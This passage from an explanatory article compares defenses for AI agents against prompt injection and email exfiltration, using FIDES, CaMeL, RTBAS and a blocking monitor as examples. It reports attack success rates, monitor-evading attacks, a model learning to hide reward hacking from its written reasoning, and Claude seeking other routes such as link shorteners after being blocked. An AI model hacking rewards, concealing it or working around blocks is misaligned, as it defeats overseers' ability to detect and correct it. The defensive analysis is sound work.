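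| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| Agent that starts by choosing the tools it needs (Tool Filter) | 20 | Not compared |
| Agent that never reads untrusted text | 0 | 47% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The label checks stopped the attacks even on the ordinary agent, but halved the number of tasks it completed. Hiding the untrusted text reduced that loss. Compared with an undefended agent, FIDES prevented 152 successful attacks, but its task completion rate was still 34 percentage points lower.

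The size of the loss depends on the job. FIDES with checks completed 59% of office tasks, compared with 75% for the undefended agent. In banking the figures were 53% and 99%. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the checks block the payment, as they should. In about 44% of banking tasks, but only 5% of office tasks, the next step depended on data the agent had to read.

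A better model reduced the loss. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer of the mistakes that Costa and colleagues saw, such as confusing variable names, but it still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

The zeros in the table also need care because AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after reading the records. They excluded attacks that the policy blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text without leaking secrets or changing the agent's plan. An attack that makes the agent send Ruth a misleading summary might fall into the last group.

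The researchers also labeled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Designers don't know which fields future attacks will use, and if they mistakenly label a field as trusted, instructions in that field can pass every check.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt-injection attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. That is a smaller loss in completed tasks than FIDES showed, but it doesn't justify ranking the two, because the results come from separate tests and the underlying model strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes.

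These results don't show how labels compare with a detector that reads incoming text and raises an alarm. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with Tool Filter because Tool Filter had the best published results among defenses that depend on a model's judgment. But Tool Filter asks the model to remove tools it won't need before it starts, which is closer to removal than to monitoring. Shah and Kathrotia cite another system, RTBAS, in which models judge which earlier data influenced a tool call. RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks on AgentDojo and completed slightly fewer tasks. But it also enforces labels, so it isn't a pure detector either.

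### Using a monitor as a gate

The clearest evidence for monitoring comes from the software behind the consequence screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The software traces where each file's contents came from and compares the next action with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to judge, "unknown".

The researchers gave the monitor 120 actions that broke a user's rules and 120 that didn't. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. About 95% of its alerts were correct in this test, where half of the actions were violations. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alerts would be correct.

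A second test measured the effect of letting the monitor block actions. The researchers ran two agents up to the first risky step, then continued each run in two ways: once with every action allowed, and once with the monitor blocking any action it classified as a violation or unknown.

| Agent | Gate | Attacked runs with an unauthorized effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
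| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

Since each pair of runs was identical up to the risky step, the gate probably caused the difference. If the same monitor had only written alerts to a log, all 52 effects in the first row would still have happened. The gate added about 24 milliseconds to a check and required no extra language model calls, so speed is not a good reason to check only afterwards.

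The gate did worse when part of the record was missing. Its detection of violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77% because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't classify. The researchers suggest passing these cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That would allow some of the blocked harmless tasks to be completed, if there were few enough cases for people to review properly.

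Attacks designed to get past the monitor lowered the same detection rate to 75%, and 12 of 120 runs then had an unauthorized effect. These attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could watch the monitor and adapt might do better. The agents were also small models working on scripted scenarios.

The label checks in FIDES let no counted attacks through but lowered the task completion rate by 34 percentage points. The gate let unauthorized effects through in about 5% of attacked runs and lowered the completion rate by three points. If those figures held at a company where 1% of runs faced an attack, the labels would be worth the extra failed tasks only if an unauthorized effect did about 600 times as much damage as a failed task. That could be true of a leaked customer database but is unlikely for a misplaced calendar entry.

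Existing findings on removal and monitoring may well not carry over to other settings, because the studies used different agents, tasks and attacks. No published experiment has compared the two designs under the same conditions. A fair test would measure harm, completed tasks, minutes of human review and the delay before detection under each design. It would also need attacks that adapt to each defense, because a benchmark of known attacks favors whichever design was built to counter them.

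### When training hides the warning sign

Some monitors rely on signs the model produces, such as the reasoning it writes before it acts, and training can make those signs disappear while the behavior continues. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

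According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. If the features in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have thought the training was working.

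In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A company could make the same mistake by training an email agent to avoid setting off the monitor on outgoing mail. The agent might learn to stop sending secrets, or it might learn wording that the monitor misses. Alarms would fall in either case. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A company can also keep at least one monitor out of training and use it to check whether the behavior has changed.

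Removing a tool's Bcc field doesn't carry this risk, because the limit works regardless of what the agent writes or intends. Blocking a call in the harness also avoids it, as long as nobody trains the model on the blocks. An agent may still look for another route in the same run, as Claude did with link shorteners, so designers should treat repeated blocked attempts as a reason to stop the task.

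### A blind copy under four designs

In the earlier example, a stranger receives a blind copy of the report for Ruth. The agent may have requested the copy in its tool call, or the tool may have added it later, as postmark-mcp did. The table shows how the four positions apply to each case.

| Design | The agent requests the copy | The tool adds the copy | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
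| Remove the channel | The harness rejects the call, because the tool has no Bcc field | The missing field makes no difference | The agent can't add useful copies |
| Show the exact effect before approval | The card names the stranger, and the reviewer has to notice | The card names only Ruth | A reviewer has to read every card |
| Hold the email back until review | The reviewer can see the stranger and discard the email | The stranger appears only if the queue holds the finished message | Emails wait for a reviewer |
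| Record everything and audit it | The harness log names the stranger, but the email has gone | Only the mail provider's log names the stranger, and the email has gone | Very little, apart from storage and privacy |

The table is inferred from how the four designs work, because nobody has tested all of them on the same blind copy. The closest measurement covers one cell. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 models an accurate card for a blind copy that the agent had requested, and all 15 refused it, though people would probably miss some blind copies.

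If the agent requests the copy, removal is the best of the four options for a tool that only sends monthly reports. It needs no reviewer and sacrifices almost no functionality, because an administrator can still set a fixed compliance copy. For an agent that often has good reasons to copy people in, a card or a queue makes more sense.

If the tool adds the copy, the first two designs fail completely, because the stranger isn't in the tool call. Information-flow control has the same blind spot if it checks only the call. The company needs a check on the finished message, at the mail provider or at a gateway just in front of it. The rule is simple:

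actual recipients ⊆ approved recipients.

A message may go only to people named in the approved call or by the administrator. A gateway can apply this rule before delivery and stop the first stolen email. A nightly comparison of the harness log with the provider's log applies the same rule, but only after up to a day's emails have been sent.

Distribution lists would cause false alarms, because a message to one approved address turns into many deliveries. The gateway can avoid this by checking addresses before the provider expands the lists. The harness must supply the approved set, because an untrustworthy tool could add an unapproved address to a set it supplied itself.

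A check at the provider also covers only what passes through that provider, so the tool should not be able to connect to anything else, as in the rebuilt email tool. It should have to use the company's own account, so that every email it sends appears in the log that someone checks.
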